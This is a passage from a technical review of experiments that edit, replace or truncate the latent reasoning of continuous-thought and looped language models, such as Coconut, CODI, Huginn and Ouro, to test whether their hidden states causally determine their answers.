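where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer. The condition keeps a model from losing points on questions it couldn't answer in the first place. Coconut on GPT-2 answered 391 of the 405 original questions correctly and followed the edit on 65 of them, so it scored $65/391 \approx 0.166$. With the same base model, written reasoning scored 0.725, CODI 0.038 and a model trained to answer directly 0.003. Coconut was much more accurate than the text model on the original questions, at 96.5% against 75.6%, but followed far fewer edits.

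The edit doesn't change any reasoning state, so the test is the same for text and latent models. Redundancy also can't explain a low score, because the edit makes the old answer wrong and any route that traced the links would have to give a new one.

To test whether Coconut fails on edited questions of any kind, Jin and colleagues also made edits that left the answer unchanged, which was possible for 345 of the pairs. The final Coconut model answered 96.81% of these correctly, against 20.87% when the edit switched the answer. This rules out a general failure on edited questions, but a model that ignored every edit would also do well when the answer stayed the same.

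A model that guessed between the two candidates would follow about half of the edits, so the direct-answer model's score of 0.003 means that it kept its old answer. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) describe a shortcut that could cause this. In ProsQA, the correct candidate tends to have fewer incoming links than the wrong one. They trained small models on similar questions and then redirected irrelevant links to one candidate or the other. Redirecting the links strongly affected the accuracy of a direct-answer model and a pause-token model, but had much less effect on their latent models.

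Jin and colleagues' edits push a model that uses this shortcut toward the wrong answer. In Eva's question, one link leads to gerpus and two lead to boompus. After the edit, none leads to gerpus and three lead to boompus, so a model that preferred the candidate with fewer links would favor gerpus even more strongly. Every edit adds a link to the new answer, which makes the test especially hard for a model that uses this cue. A low score is therefore good evidence of a shortcut, but the model may still trace links to some extent, with the cue outweighing what it traces.

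Jin and colleagues acknowledge that high scores are also open to doubt. In the edited question, no statement mentions gerpus any more, so a model could reject that answer without following Eva's links. Cheng and Zhang also found that their text model chose its first step partly by counting links around the possible next concepts. Editing the last link would not expose this shortcut, because a model could use it for the first step, follow the remaining links properly and still switch its answer.

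### The loss at the stage transitions

Coconut trained on only written steps for its first five epochs (passes through the training data). It then replaced one more written step with a continuous thought every five epochs, up to six thoughts. The table shows the GPT-2 run. The last column gives the share of original questions whose answers changed when Jin and colleagues replaced all the thoughts with random noise of the same length.

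| Epoch | Thoughts | Accuracy | Edits followed | Score | Answers changed by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 53.8% | 172 | 78.9% | |
| 10 | 1 | 67.9% | 198 | 72.0% | 10.1% |
| 15 | 2 | 79.5% | 220 | 68.3% | 6.5% |
| 16 | 3 | 83.7% | 128 | 37.8% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 3 | 90.6% | 104 | 28.3% | 3.8% |
| 48 | 6 | 96.5% | 65 | 16.6% | 0.0% |

Between epoch 11, when the second latent thought was introduced, and epoch 20, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% while the response to edits fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen steady improvement. Most of the drop in response to edits happened in a single epoch, when the third thought replaced another written step. In two more training runs with different random seeds, the response fell by 45 and 39 percentage points at the same transition. With Coconut on Llama, it fell by 42.3 points over the corresponding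 two stages.

Jin and colleagues kept one run at two thoughts for six extra epochs to test whether the transition or more training caused the loss. The score stayed between 64% and 69%, then fell from 65% to 44% in the first epoch with three thoughts, which suggests that the transition caused the loss.

The transition removes written steps. ProsQA solutions have at least three steps, so with two thoughts Coconut still wrote at least one step of every solution. At the third thought, three-step solutions became fully latent, and their score fell the most. Longer solutions kept some written steps, and their score fell less. Coconut's early response to edits may therefore have come largely from the steps it was still writing.

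The noise results fit this reading. At epoch 15 the model followed 68% of edits, but replacing both thoughts with noise changed only 6.5% of its answers on the original questions and about 11% on the edited ones. These figures may understate how much the model used the thoughts, because it could have recovered some of the lost information while writing the remaining steps. Still, its measured reliance on the thoughts in this task was low from the start and then fell to zero, which agrees with what Aswal and colleagues found when they removed the thoughts from finished models.

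Jin and colleagues also tested whether noise lost its effect on the same questions where Coconut stopped following edits. They selected 68 pairs where the model followed the edit at epoch 15 but kept its old answer at epochs 16 and 48. On the edited versions, noise weakened the model's preferred answer less after this transition than before. But the effect of noise also declined on pairs where the model followed the edit at both epoch 15 and epoch 48, so the two changes are not tightly linked.

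CODI on GPT-2 hardly responded to edits even at its earliest checkpoint, so it had no comparable sensitivity to lose. The set-up may be part of the reason. Jin and colleagues had to adapt CODI to ProsQA and did not check their version against CODI's published results. They also kept the last written step in the training data, whereas Shen and colleagues had left it out.

### Zeros, averages and noise

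The measured effect of replacing latent thoughts can depend heavily on what replaces them. In CODI on Llama, replacing every thought with zeros changed 36.91% of answers. Replacing each with the average thought at its position changed 0.39%, and using noise of the same length as the original thoughts changed 1.40%.

None of these replacements contains information specific to the question. If the answers depended on such information, averages and noise should have changed many of them too. Zeros probably changed so many answers because they were off-distribution. Testing with only zeros would have given an estimate of the model's reliance on its thoughts almost a hundred times higher than testing with only averages.

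Setting latent states to zero does not always change the most answers. In Coconut on GPT-2 at epoch 6, noise changed 11% to 14% of answers, depending on the training run, while zeros changed fewer than 10% and averages at most 1%. This weakens Li and colleagues' argument that zeros are a fair way to compare models.

### Two-choice and open-ended answers

Reliance on thoughts does not always fall during training. Jin and colleagues trained two more GPT-2 models with Coconut on the same GSM8K problems. One had to give the answer as a number, and the other had to choose between two options. The table shows the share of answers that changed when the team replaced all the thoughts.

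| Replacement | Open-ended, epoch 4 | Open-ended, epoch 25 | Two-choice, epoch 4 | Two-choice, epoch 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 64.1% | 87.4% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Thoughts from another question | 88.7% | 93.2% | 33.3% | 11.3% |

Between these epochs the number of thoughts grew from two to six, leaving the model less written reasoning to use. That would explain the rise in sensitivity for open-ended answers. The two-choice model went through the same stages but became less sensitive, so it must have learned another way to choose.

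The answer options may have provided a shortcut. The open-ended model solved 35.6% of validation problems. A model that solved only those and guessed on the rest would get about 68% right with two options, but the two-choice model got 86.8%. It could apparently reject many wrong options without working out the exact number. Some wrong options were intermediate results from the solution, and others were simple alterations of the right answer, such as its double or half.

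The comparison is limited because the models differed in more than answer format. Each started from a separate model trained on written steps in its own format. Open-ended answers also change more easily, especially when they are wrong, and about two thirds of them were wrong here.

The two-choice format also makes corrections harder to interpret. At the final checkpoint, replacing the latent thoughts with zeros corrected 18.0% of the model's wrong answers. Jin and colleagues conclude that the original thoughts sometimes interfere with the correct answer. But random disruption would produce some corrections too, because with two options any switch away from a wrong answer gives the right one.

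### Changing the training to prevent the loss

Once they had traced the loss to the removal of written steps, Jin and colleagues tried two remedies. When Coconut replaces a step, the model no longer has a target to predict at that point. Latent supervision restores one. It trains each thought to predict the first token of the concept that the replaced step would have reached. In Eva's question, the first thought should predict the start of "zumpus" and the second the start of "jompus". The loss becomes

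$$L = -\frac{1}{|T|+m}\left[\sum_{t\in T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(c_j \mid h_j)\right]$$

where $T$ is the set of remaining text tokens $x_t$, $m$ is the number of replaced steps, $h_j$ is the thought that replaces step $j$, and $c_j$ is its target token. Ordinary Coconut has only the first sum, averaged over the text tokens.

The other remedy, stage replay, returns each example to an earlier stage with a probability of 0.3, so that the model keeps training on written steps. The runs in the table started from epoch 5, before any step had become latent, and used a shortened schedule. Jin and colleagues tested each model with all six thoughts, then with two thoughts followed by text.

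| Training | Accuracy, six thoughts | Edits followed, six thoughts | Accuracy, two thoughts | Edits followed, two thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Coconut | 89.6% | 10.1% | 89.5% | 10.1% |
| Latent supervision | 95.6% | 29.6% | 84.6% | 27.4% |
| Stage replay | 91.7% | 9.3% | 83.6% | 53.2% |
| Both | 95.8% | 28.2% | 88.0% | 55.5% |

Latent supervision nearly tripled the response to edits with six thoughts and also raised accuracy. The model still followed fewer than a third of the edits, compared with 72.5% for the text model. Replay made no difference when all the reasoning was latent but helped when the model could write some of its steps, which again suggests that the response comes from the text.

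Standard Coconut scored almost the same with two thoughts as with six, which suggests that it no longer wrote out the missing steps. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) directly observed that Coconut often went straight to the answer on GSM8K when they gave it fewer thoughts than usual. They suspect that the later training stages had overwritten what the earlier ones taught. Reducing the number of latent thoughts may therefore test a different behaviour at different points in training.

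### Weak and strong supervision

Cui and colleagues asked whether models rely more on their thoughts when training specifies what the thoughts should contain. They classed Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised, because the training signal comes mainly from what follows the thoughts, and compared them with two strongly supervised methods. SIM-CoT, which they built on CODI, trains each thought so that a decoder can recover the matching written step from it. CoLaR trains its latent states to match averages over several tokens of written reasoning.

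Random noise was added to the latent reasoning just before the answer and, for comparison, to the last token of a written chain. The table gives accuracy with and without the noise.

| Method | GSM8K, GPT-2 | GSM8K, Llama 1B | ProsQA, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 34.1% → 3.8% | 37.0% → 20.6% | 97.8% → 89.0% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| CODI | 43.6% → 8.9% | 55.6% → 27.5% | 80.8% → 80.8% | 100% → 99.6% |
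| SIM-CoT | 42.2% → 7.1% | 56.0% → 10.1% | 80.6% → 75.6% | 100% → 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 18.4% → 2.8% | 25.2% → 3.3% | 77.5% → 46.8% | 98.2% → 60.9% |
| Written steps | 43.6% → 0.1% | 61.7% → 0.0% | 81.0% → 0.0% | 90.6% → 0.4% |

The noise vectors were typically more than 100 times as long as the thought vectors. Where accuracy survived, then, the models must have been able to answer without the damaged states. The drops are harder to interpret. On ProsQA, guessing between the candidates would score about 50%, so a text model that falls to 0.4% has stopped giving usable answers, even though it could still read the rest of its written chain. This drop shows how badly the noise disrupted the model and cannot be compared directly with the latent results.

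The closest comparison is between CODI and SIM-CoT, which adds step-by-step supervision to CODI. On GSM8K with Llama, their normal accuracy was almost equal, but noise reduced CODI's to 27.5% and SIM-CoT's to 10.1%. This supports the view that stronger supervision makes a model depend more on its thoughts. But the difference nearly disappears on GPT-2, and SIM-CoT kept most of its ProsQA accuracy under noise on both base models.

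CoLaR was the only latent method that lost much accuracy on ProsQA with both base models. When Cui and colleagues gave it no latent steps, its accuracy also fell to about 50% on ProsQA and nearly zero on GSM8K. But even with its latent steps, CoLaR's GSM8K accuracy on Llama is 25.2%, below the roughly 30% that Shen and colleagues got from a model trained to answer directly. CoLaR may depend on latent states partly because it answers so poorly without them.

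Cui and colleagues argue that a drawback of stronger supervision is that it leaves less room for several possible solutions. They sampled 100 answers per GSM8K question and counted the distinct ones. On GPT-2, an improved version of Coconut averaged 15.8 distinct answers and CoLaR averaged 3.2. The trade-off is less clear in other comparisons. SIM-CoT gave slightly more distinct answers than CODI on both base models, and CoLaR did too on Llama.

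Cui and colleagues also changed Coconut's training on ProsQA by mixing earlier-stage examples into later stages and, early in training, having the model predict only the next step after its thoughts. With both changes, noise cut accuracy from 93.6% to 4.4%. With only one of them, accuracy under noise stayed above 93%. They conclude that the combination removed the shortcut. However, 4.4% is again far below guessing, so the noise must have done more than erase the reasoning. Editing the question would be a better check, because it would show whether the retrained model follows the links when nothing disturbs its states.

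### What a question edit cannot locate

Editing the question shows whether a model responds to a changed link, but not where the reasoning happens. A model that switches its answer from gerpus to boompus might have traced the links in its thoughts, in written steps, or while reading the question.

To find where Coconut carried the changed path, Jin and colleagues copied its thoughts between the original and edited versions of each question, in both directions, at epochs 15, 16 and 48. If the thoughts carried the path, copying them should have changed the answer, but copying all of them changed only two of 2,430 answers. Even at epoch 15, when Coconut still followed most edits, its thoughts did not determine which answer it gave. The model had access to its own question throughout and could have worked out the answer again from that.

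Cheng and Zhang combined the same two operations in a model without that direct path. They trained four-layer networks from scratch on 400,000 questions, with no written steps to imitate. One of these, the bottleneck model, must answer from six continuous thoughts alone. They edited each question by swapping the ends of two links, one on the correct path and one on a matching wrong path. This switches the answer but keeps the number of links to each concept the same, so the link-counting shortcut cannot explain the result. They then copied a single thought from the edited run into the original run and let the model recompute the later thoughts.

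On eight-step problems with a swap at the fourth link, copying the most effective thought raised the share of answers that switched by 69.9 percentage points. Swaps near the start of the path affected the answer through early thoughts, and deeper swaps only through later ones. This fits a model that works outwards from the starting point, although each thought seemed to cover more than one link. After training on problems of three to six steps, the model also generalised to problems of seven to twelve steps, on which the text model did worst.

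A second latent model, which still had access to the question while answering, also generalised well, but copying its latent thoughts gave a less clear pattern. The pause-token model showed no such pattern.

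## Cutting and disturbing the loops of recurrent-depth models

Cheng and Zhang got their clearest result from copying single thoughts in a model that had no access to the question while it answered. Access to the question matters just as much in recurrent-depth models. Of the two best-studied designs, Huginn receives the question again at every loop, while the Ouro models (1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters) receive it only at the start.

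### What counts as a step

A step in these models is one pass through the looped layers. Huginn loops only four layers, whereas Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, built Ouro to loop its whole stack. The larger Ouro runs all 48 of its layers four times. If $M$ is the stack and $W$ turns a state into scores for the next token, then

$$h^{(0)} = \text{emb}(x), \qquad h^{(t)} = M(h^{(t-1)}), \qquad p^{(t)} = \text{softmax}(W h^{(t)})$$

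The question $x$ appears only in the first equation, so it can affect the answer only through the state. In Huginn's update, $s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$, the question's representation $e$ is a direct input to every loop.

The loops run at every position in the text, including the question's tokens. Unlike deleting written steps, cutting loops therefore also reduces how thoroughly the model processes the question.

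Both models learned to answer from intermediate loops. Huginn's training used random loop counts, while Ouro's training scored its prediction after every loop. Ouro also has an exit gate, which gives a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping at loop $t$ if the model has got that far. The probability of stopping at exactly that loop is

$$p(t) = \lambda_t \prod_{j<t}(1-\lambda_j)$$

with whatever remains assigned to the last loop. The model stops once the running total reaches a chosen threshold. On ordinary text, Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, measured average probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 for the four loops. With a threshold of 0.5, a token with these values would stop after the third loop, where the total is 0.51.

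### Stopping after fewer loops

Stopping the loops early is the latent equivalent of truncating a written chain of thought. A failed attempt to train Huginn shows that this test can detect unused loops. Geiping and colleagues found that the failed model predicted text equally well with 1 loop and with 32, because it had learned not to use the state from the previous loop. After they changed the normalisation and lowered the learning rate, the model from the next run predicted text better with more loops.

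In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) measured how much worse the fully trained Huginn predicts text when it stops early. They calculated its loss on 200 mathematical documents, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, in nats. The last column of the table comes from Lu and colleagues, who told Huginn to answer GSM8K questions without writing any steps.

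| Loops | Loss, in nats | Correct next tokens | GSM8K accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9942 | 36.2% | |
| 4 | 1.5897 | 61.3% | 3.11% |
| 8 | 1.2376 | 69.0% | 4.47% |
| 16 | 1.1546 | 71.0% | 4.78% |
| 32 | 1.1528 | 71.0% | 4.93% |

Halving Huginn's loops from 32 to 16 raises the loss by 0.0018 nats, which lowers the typical probability of a correct token by about 0.2%. Elsewhere in the study, the figure is 0.0009 nats. Going from one loop to four accounts for about three quarters of the total improvement. Huginn clearly uses its loops, but the last 16 barely improve its predictions on this text.

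An average can hide a large effect on a few tokens. Suppose only one token in 500 needed the later loops, and stopping early divided its probability by about 2.5, which raises its loss by 0.9 nats. The average increase in loss over all tokens would be 0.0018 nats. The result of a calculation could be such a token, while most of the words around it are easy to predict.

Geiping and colleagues' benchmark results suggest that the number of useful loops depends on the task. On ARC Challenge, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt had no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Their HellaSwag figures are harder to use because the table and chart disagree. In the benchmark table, accuracy rises from 48.65% at 16 loops to 65.21% at 32, but in their chart it is already near its peak after 8. The table may combine two ways of scoring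 the answers.

### What else changes when the loops stop

Truncation can also lower performance by giving the output layers a state unlike those they were trained on. Dau and colleagues estimated this effect by adjusting the model's overall confidence at each depth with a single number, called a temperature. The adjustment explained none of the gap between 1 loop and 32 in Huginn, but it explained 25.6% in Sona, their own 543-million-parameter model trained at a fixed depth.

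They then trained Sona for 1,000 more steps with varying depths. The share of the gap that the adjustment explained fell from 29.9% to 5.1%, but it was still 27.3% after 1,000 extra steps at a fixed depth. The harm from stopping early therefore depends partly on whether training included early stops.

Dau and colleagues also argue that truncation exaggerates the value of depth in Sona, which runs two looped blocks four times each. The loss was 2.64 after one block application, 1.96 when that first application was repeated to make eight, and 1.22 after the full sequence of eight. They attribute the drop from 2.64 to 1.96, which is 47.9% of the gap between one application and the full sequence, to the number of applications and "not depth".

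That conclusion seems too strong. If each repetition works on the state the last one produced, eight repetitions are still eight sequential operations, and sequential computation is the main thing looping is supposed to provide. Dau and colleagues note that the distinction cannot apply to Huginn, because looping in Huginn means repeating the same block. Their control better supports the claim that Sona gains little from treating its first four iterations differently.

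### Answers that change between loops

In Ouro, stopping early and reading an intermediate answer are the same test. A loop's output depends only on that loop and earlier ones, so for a fixed text, the token read after loop 2 is the token the model would produce if it stopped there. Wang and Reid found that the output after the third loop matched the final output for 92% of tokens.

Zhu and colleagues see no way to manipulate the latent process itself, so they observe how the answer changes between loops as a proxy for an intervention. They argue that Ouro's latent steps are better aligned with its final outputs than written reasoning is, and take this as a sign of greater causal faithfulness.

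A changed answer shows that the model had not reached its final answer by the earlier loop, much as truncation does for text, but it doesn't show which information the later loop used. Ouro's answer must depend on the state as a whole, because nothing else connects the question to the answer. To test whether Ouro reasons in steps, researchers have to change something specific inside the state, and later work found ways to do this.

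*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight looped models, including four versions of Ouro. In the Ouro models and two others, the first loop already gave the final choice for 76–89% of the tokens in the model's answers. In Huginn, only 33% of tokens were settled after the first loop, and it took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops to settle 90%.

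Running more loops can also make predictions worse. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six loops, though it was trained with four, and the smaller model's accuracy at predicting the next word of a prompt fell from 0.605 to 0.580. On most datasets, the versions of Ouro tuned for reasoning predicted prompts best after one or two loops. Predicting prompts doesn't test problem solving, so this result doesn't show that the later loops are useless for reasoning.

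### Looking for a latent chain of thought

Lu and colleagues looked for intermediate results in Huginn's loops using short sums such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the 6 should appear before the 7 if the model calculates step by step. Huginn solved only 19% of their 2,000 sums. They kept 67 correctly answered sums whose intermediate and final results were different single digits.

The intermediate number and the final answer both rose quickly towards the top of the model's ranked outputs, with the final answer ahead. In most examples the order reversed at around the sixth loop, which Lu and colleagues did not explain. They found little evidence of a latent chain of thought but did not rule one out.

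This evidence is purely observational, and it depends on how the state is decoded. Applying the logit lens to the state at the end of a loop produced words such as "friendships" and "impulse". Passing the same state through Huginn's two output layers before decoding it produced digits. An intermediate result could therefore be present in a form that neither method reveals.

Their only intervention was changing the number of loops on GSM8K. The model solved about 24 more of the 1,319 questions with 32 loops than with 4, and going up to 256 brought no further gain. With written steps, accuracy was 24.9% or 38.1%, depending on how strictly they extracted the answer. The extra loops clearly did not replace written steps, but the model solved fewer than 5% of the questions without writing steps, which leaves little chance to observe latent reasoning.

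Written reasoning also depends on the loops. In Geiping and colleagues' tests with written steps, Huginn scored at least 34.8% on GSM8K with 32 loops and zero with one. Each written token passes through the loops, so running fewer loops can degrade every step of a chain.

### How a disturbed state recovers

Dau and colleagues measured how quickly later loops correct a disturbance to an earlier state. They added random noise one tenth as large as the state at an intermediate loop, then tracked the size of the difference it made. If $\delta_g$ is the difference $g$ loops later, the per-loop ratio $q$ describes its average rate of change, roughly

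$$\lVert \delta_g \rVert \approx q^g \, \lVert \delta_0 \rVert$$

For Huginn, $q$ was 0.892, so disturbances shrank, which is called contraction. Disturbances grew in versions of Sona, where $q$ was between 1.053 and 1.069, and in two ordinary models, where $q$ was 1.011 and 1.060 per layer.

If a disturbance in Huginn shrank by exactly this factor in each loop, $0.892^{16} \approx 0.16$ of it would remain after 16 loops and less than 3% after 32. The real rate probably varies. Dau and colleagues report that noise grew more than 80-fold across the 28 layers of one ordinary model, Qwen3-1.7B, yet $1.060^{28}$ is only about 5. The ratio is therefore a rough summary, and multiplying it repeatedly gives unreliable estimates.

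A toy model shows why repair makes interventions hard to interpret. Suppose the state is a single number that moves towards the team problem's answer at each loop:

$$s_i = 24 + 0.892\,(s_{i-1} - 24)$$

Starting from 0, one loop gives only 2.6, so the model needs many loops to get near 24. If an experimenter changes the state to 7 with 16 loops left, it ends at about 21.3. If the same change is made with 32 loops left, the state reaches 23.6, which rounds to 24, so the early edit doesn't change the answer even though the state carries the whole calculation.

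This robustness comes from the same loop repairing its own state, unlike the redundancy in continuous-thought models, where another route may supply the answer. Geiping and colleagues compare this convergence to gradient descent, which moves from an arbitrary start towards a solution, using the data at every step. When they started each token from the previous token's final state instead of a random one, Huginn settled only one or two loops sooner on average.

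Training with varied loop counts does not seem enough to produce contraction. In Dau and colleagues' experiment with Sona, it lowered the ratio only from 1.069 to 1.053. They do not know why Huginn contracts, since it also differs from the other models in size, data and design.

Olszowiec and colleagues' noise tests seem to show an even larger difference between designs. Ouro gave normal answers when the noise was as large as the state it was added to, misread requests at twice that size, and produced broken or unrelated text at four times. Noise 50 times as large as the state left Huginn and two similar models largely unaffected.

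The edits were not equivalent, though, because Olszowiec and colleagues added noise to Ouro's embedded question, which the model receives only once, and to Huginn's starting state, which was already random. The result confirms that Huginn's starting state hardly matters, but it doesn't show how the two models compare at recovering from damage to reasoning already under way. Adding noise to both models' states halfway through the loops would be a better comparison.

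### Carrying an answer forward or deriving it again

Wang and Reid made more specific edits to Ouro-2.6B and Huginn. They calculated how small changes to an earlier state $h_v$ affect a later state $h_t$, and averaged the results over 1,000 passages of text to get a matrix $J_v$. This gives a direction $d$ for each word, which an experimenter can remove from a state:

$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right], \qquad d = \frac{J_v^\top u}{\lVert J_v^\top u \rVert}, \qquad h_v' = h_v - (h_v \cdot d)\,d$$

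Here $u$ is the vector the model uses to score that word as an output. This method, the Jacobian lens, can also identify which words a state represents.

One test prompt mentions the currency of the country shaped like a boot. Ouro's first loop contained readable words such as "boots" and "footwear", and its second contained "Italy", which was not in the prompt. Wang and Reid used their averaged matrix to carry the second loop's state into the third. "Italy" was not readable in the result, but it was readable in the third loop's actual state. They conclude that Ouro destroys such content at the end of each loop and recomputes it in the next.

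"Destroys" may be too strong. Ouro's training makes the state at the end of each loop directly readable as an output word. The information may therefore change form there rather than disappear, and an averaged linear map could miss it in its new form. The next loop has only this state to work from, so it must recover "Italy" either from a changed representation of the word or from what the state still holds about the question.

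When Huginn was prompted for the capital of the country famous for sushi, the answer "Tokyo" became readable by the second or third loop and stayed readable through the 16th. Two interventions on the repeated input suggest that this persistence is not due to memory.

First, Wang and Reid weakened $e$ from a chosen loop onwards. When they reduced it to a quarter of its strength or less, the model's next word changed on all eight prompts, even if they weakened it only in the last four loops. When they removed $e$ completely from the eighth loop onwards, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop, then to around 40,000, which is chance level. But Huginn always received $e$ during training, so some of the collapse could be disruption caused by the unfamiliar condition.

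The second intervention is more convincing. They replaced $e$ with the representation of another prompt that differed by one word, and left the state alone. In all 30 runs the output switched to the new prompt's answer, even when the replacement began at the 12th of 16 loops. The old answer faded within about two loops. Random disruption would not produce the correct new answer every time. However, the 30 runs came from only three pairs of prompts.

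Huginn thus keeps recalculating its intermediate answer from the question. Dau and colleagues' ratio implies that about 80% of a disturbance remains after two loops ($0.892^2$), but this does not contradict Huginn's two-loop memory. The ratio measures how far a noisy state differs from a normal one while the question stays the same. In the swap, a new question pushes the state towards a different answer.

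### Editing one loop or several

Wang and Reid also swapped one intermediate concept for another in 192 trials and counted how often the answer changed to the one the new concept implied. For example, if one country is replaced with another, the answer should change to fit the new country. In separate tests, they removed either the single direction for a concept in the prompt or the ten directions that best reconstructed each state. The table gives the share of swaps that worked and the share of correct answers that stayed correct after each removal.

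| Loops edited | Ouro, swap worked | Ouro, kept after removing 1 / 10 | Huginn, swap worked | Huginn, kept after removing 1 / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chosen loops | 38% | 71% / 0% | 13% | 61% / 4% |
| Early loops only | 21% | 100% / 14% | 3% | 100% / 96% |
| Last loops only | 25% | 76% / 0% | 13% | 61% / 0% |

The early edit is at the second loop in Ouro and at a short group of loops about four loops before the end in Huginn. Removing the direction of an unrelated word never changed an answer, and removing ten random directions left 88% of Ouro's answers and 93% of Huginn's intact.

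In Ouro, swaps at a single loop failed for two reasons. First, later loops can undo an early edit. When Wang and Reid edited only the second loop, the new answer in failed trials reached a median rank of 7 but fell to 44 by the fourth loop, while the original answer returned to first place. Second, a late edit has to overcome an answer that is already settled. When they edited only the fourth loop, the original answer already ranked first, and the new one rose only to a median rank of 11.

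Removing one concept from Ouro's second loop changed none of 42 answers, but removing ten directions changed 36. Testing only the first edit could therefore lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the second loop was irrelevant. The wider edit may overstate the loop's role, however, because it could also erase parts of the question that Ouro cannot recover. Huginn receives the question again, and 27 of its 28 answers did not change after the same kind of early edit.

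### Replacing the whole state

Swapping Huginn's repeated input also shows what patching a whole state would do. After the switch, the model processes the second prompt from the first prompt's state, which amounts to an activation patch from another question. The model still gave the second prompt's answer in all 30 runs, so the flip rate was zero, even with as few as four loops left. Yet the same model solves no GSM8K problems when it runs only one loop.

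The same patch in Ouro would give the opposite result. If an experimenter replaced the state at every position after the second loop, the new state would contain the donor run's question. The remaining loops would then do exactly what they did in the donor run, so the answer would follow the donor 100% of the time, compared with 0% in the other model. This difference would come mainly from where the question enters each model, not from how either one reasons.

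Smaller patches would be more informative, such as the same-value and different-value averages that Cywinski and colleagues used on continuous thoughts. An experimenter would have to repeat the patch at every remaining loop in Ouro, and apply it within about two loops of the end in Huginn.

Few researchers have tried such interventions on looped models. In 2025, Lu and colleagues listed activation patching as future work. In the earlier studies that Olszowiec and colleagues review, researchers mostly read the states or scored the answer after each loop, usually in Huginn and Ouro. Wang and Reid believe theirs is the first full set of causal tests of this type on a looped model. They tested only one pretrained model of each design, plus a reasoning-tuned version of Ouro that gave similar results. Their swaps worked for countries, months and animals, but with numbers, neither model switched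 to the implied answer in any of 48 trials. None of these looped-model experiments has yet successfully patched an intermediate number, such as the 8 in the team problem.

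## Whether answer changes can be compared across formats

Researchers have changed the reasoning in all three formats but have rarely made the same change in more than one. The table lists eleven of these tests with one result from each.

| Study | Step | Replacement | Later steps | Task | Answer format | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | One sentence | The sentence with a mistake | Recomputed | AQuA | Five options | Area over the curve | 0.52 |
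| Swaroop and colleagues | One written step | An irrelevant fact | Recomputed | GSM8K | Open-ended | Log-probability lost | 0.58 |
| Ye and colleagues | One written step | A false step | Deleted | GSM8K | Open-ended | Share of margin lost | 96.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, text | All written steps | Another question's steps | None left | MMLU | Four options | Flip rate | 52.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, thoughts | All five thoughts | Another question's thoughts | None left | MMLU | Four options | Flip rate | 17.9% |
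| *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* | One of six thoughts | Zeros | Recomputed | GSM8K | Open-ended | Flip rate | Roughly 10–20% |
| Aswal and colleagues | All six thoughts | Nothing | None left | GSM8K | Open-ended | Accuracy lost | 28 points |
| Jin and colleagues | All six thoughts | Noise | None left | ProsQA | Two candidates | Flip rate | 0.0% |
| Cywinski and colleagues | All latent vectors | The original vectors, with the question's numbers blurred | None left | Three-step word problems | Open-ended | Accuracy | About 20% |
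| Dau and colleagues | One loop | Nothing, for the last 16 of 32 loops | None left | Mathematical text | Next token | Rise in loss | 0.0018 nats |
| Wang and Reid | One loop's state | The state with one concept swapped | Recomputed | Short factual prompts | Open-ended | Switch to the implied answer | 38% |

Only the two rows from Zhang and colleagues share a task, an answer format and a measure. Even there, the written steps could end with a stated answer that the model could copy. Every other pair differs in the task, the measure or the treatment of later steps. The models also differ in size. Lanham and colleagues tested one with 175 billion parameters, while the latent models have at most about 8 billion.

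### The number of possible answers

Suppose that corrupting the reasoning makes a model pick an option at random. With $m$ options, it picks its original answer $1/m$ of the time, so the flip rate reaches only 50% with two options, 75% with four and 80% with five. On an open-ended numerical question, a random number almost never matches the original answer, so the rate can reach nearly 100%.

If a share $r$ of answers depends entirely on the reasoning and the rest don't depend on it at all, the flip rate $F$ and the rescaled rate are

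$$F = r\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right), \qquad r = \frac{F}{1 - 1/m}$$

This correction nearly removes the initial gap between the two maths models of Jin and colleagues, but their trends remain opposite. At epoch 4, replacing all the thoughts with noise changed 64.1% of open-ended answers and 31.6% of two-choice answers. Dividing the two-choice rate by 0.5 gives 63.2%, so the open-ended model no longer appears to have relied on its thoughts twice as much. By epoch 25, the open-ended rate had risen to 87.4% and the rescaled two-choice rate had fallen to 20.2%.

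The formula works only if corrupted reasoning leads to a random choice. A planted mistake that points to one wrong option can change every answer, even with two options, and the formula would then give an impossible 200%. The formula also ignores how easily wrong answers change. Jin and colleagues therefore report a second measure, the share of originally correct answers that stay correct. This measure excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, but a model that guesses between two options will still keep half of its correct answers by luck.

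A continuous measure, such as the change in an answer's probability, avoids the ceiling, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the same internal change can have very different effects on probability. Adding 2 to an answer's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.2% to 1.5% but a probability of 50% to 88%.

They generally prefer the logit difference, the kind of margin that Ye and colleagues measured, because components of the network tend to add to it directly. It also reveals effects too small to change the answer. Suppose the logit for 24 exceeds the next highest by 5 after a written chain and by 1 after continuous thoughts. An edit that reduces this margin by 2 in both formats changes only the latent model's answer.

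The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that damages the whole model makes all answers more equally likely. This can shrink a wrong answer's lead over the right one and look like a partial recovery of the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise calculating several measures and checking each answer's score.

### The size of an edit

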